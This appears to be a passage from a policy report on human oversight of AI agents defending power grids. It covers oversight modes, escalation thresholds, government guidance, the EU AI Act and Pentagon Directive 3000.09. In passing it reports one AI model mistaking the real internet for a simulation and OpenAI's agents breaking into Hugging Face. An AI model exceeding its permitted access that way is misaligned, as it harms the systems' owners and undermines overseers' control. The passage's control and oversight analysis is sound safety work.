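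Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming more competitive as the cost of continuous cyber defence rises. The argument is plausible but unproven, because he gives no figures and works for the laboratory that promotes the method. Redesigning thousands of old substations would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with those where a failure would do the most harm.

### When a person has to decide

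Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes of oversight and match them to different tasks.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safeguards in advance but take no part in routine decisions | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping an electrical cascade |
| Human on the loop | Watch the system and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
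| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | Restoring service or changing how the network connects |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and the conditions for involving people | Large outages, cyberwarfare and other crises |

They expect operators to combine these modes and switch between them. This is more realistic than choosing one mode for a whole system, because an attack can make a routine task dangerous within seconds. The difficulty is deciding when to switch.

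Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles that deal with this more directly:

- An "autonomy envelope" lists what the agent may do alone, what it may never change and how long its actions may last.
- Escalation thresholds determine when the agent must involve a person.
- Protected records let outsiders reconstruct what the agent did and why.
- Operators on both sides of a border agree in advance on how to notify each other about automated actions.

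Under their escalation rule, the agent must stop acting on its own if its action lasts too long, its confidence is too low, the risk is too high or the effects on others are too large. Suppose a utility sets the limits at 15 minutes, 95 percent confidence, 50 megawatts of customer demand and no effect on neighbouring grids. The agent could block a suspicious connection for ten minutes without approval if it stayed within the other limits. It would need approval to disconnect a substation that supplies 80 megawatts, however sure it was of an attack.

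The limit based on the AI's confidence is the weakest of the four, because an AI may be very sure of itself when it is wrong, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it mistook the real internet for a simulation. Separate software can check the other three limits without relying on the AI's judgement, since engineers can list in advance how much demand each substation supplies and which lines cross a border.

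Escalating to a person also doesn't help when the response is due within milliseconds and the person needs minutes. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose letting the agent fall back to a mode with less authority, but the attack continues if that mode excludes the necessary action. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which very fast actions the agent may take alone. If a mistake would do too much damage, it is better to leave the task to a conventional relay or redesign the equipment.

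Neither proposal includes measurements. Yazdinejad and colleagues use a deliberately simplified grid example, and Sharma and Pursiainen derive their modes from earlier research, law and technical standards. Both proposals are useful for planning, but an operator would still have to find the right thresholds by testing.

### What governments advise

Nine agencies in seven countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. The guidance asks operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need AI at all, establish clear responsibility for it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

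Several security vendors, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to that guidance. They had an interest in encouraging wider use of AI, so it is reassuring that the agencies still tell operators to consider established technology first.

The five countries' guidance on AI agents, published in May 2026, is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. It also says a person should approve any action that could do serious damage, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions.

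Taken literally, this would rule out a standing defensive agent that can disconnect a substation. The Australian Signals Directorate's separate advice on cyber defence is more permissive. It suggests that AI could carry out several planned responses at once at machine speed, with humans overseeing high-impact decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders but advised giving them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. An operator could justify or reject a standing agent depending on which document they cited.

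None of this advice creates a legal duty, and CISA states that following its principles is voluntary. A utility that ignored the advice might still have trouble explaining why after an accident. American grid companies do have to follow NERC security standards, which restrict access to important computers whether or not they run AI.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must document high-risk systems, make them robust, monitor them after sale and design them so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, that design must include built-in limits that the system cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit full automation.

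The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028.

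Even then, the duties may not apply to defensive AI. Under Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the 2024 Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. This makes sense for software that scans emails, because its failure rarely injures anyone. Other EU law still requires infrastructure operators to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, but those rules do not replace the AI Act's requirements for human oversight.

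An amendment in July 2026 makes the position less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old definition of a safety component risked covering too many systems. The supplier's stated purpose now helps determine whether a system has a safety function. However, a system also qualifies if its failure "would endanger health and safety", according to the amendment's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

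A regulator could use that wording to argue that an agent able to disconnect a hospital's power is high-risk. The agent's supplier could answer that the product is solely for cybersecurity. The regulator would have the better argument, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a supplier has a reason to describe its product as a security tool.

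The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and the Act's recitals describe international law as a more suitable framework for military AI. An army's defensive agent could therefore have far more authority than a utility's without being subject to any of the Act's requirements.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, binds the military, but the Pentagon can change it without Congress. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

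Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or very large attacks do not need that approval, provided that they target objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. Phalanx is the obvious example, because missiles leave little time to respond and such guns have been in service for a long time. These weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement.

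The directive's exception for cyber capabilities is much broader, because the policy does not apply to them. One reason is that ordinary firewalls block traffic automatically, and senior officials could not review each one as they would a missile. Another is that the military has separate procedures for approving cyber operations. But Project Griffin's agents would fall outside the directive even if they could change networks across the Army. The Army has asked for a kill switch, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require one.

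Critics can fairly object that these exceptions apply where AI may have the widest authority and the least time for human review. The objection is weaker for a ship's gun, which has limited range and ammunition, than for software that can act on thousands of computers at once. A product's purpose is also a poor guide to its risk, since one cybersecurity product may only read network traffic while another can disconnect a power station. Lawmakers could keep a simple exception for software that only observes or briefly blocks connections, and apply the full duties to any agent that can move physical equipment or shut down an essential service.
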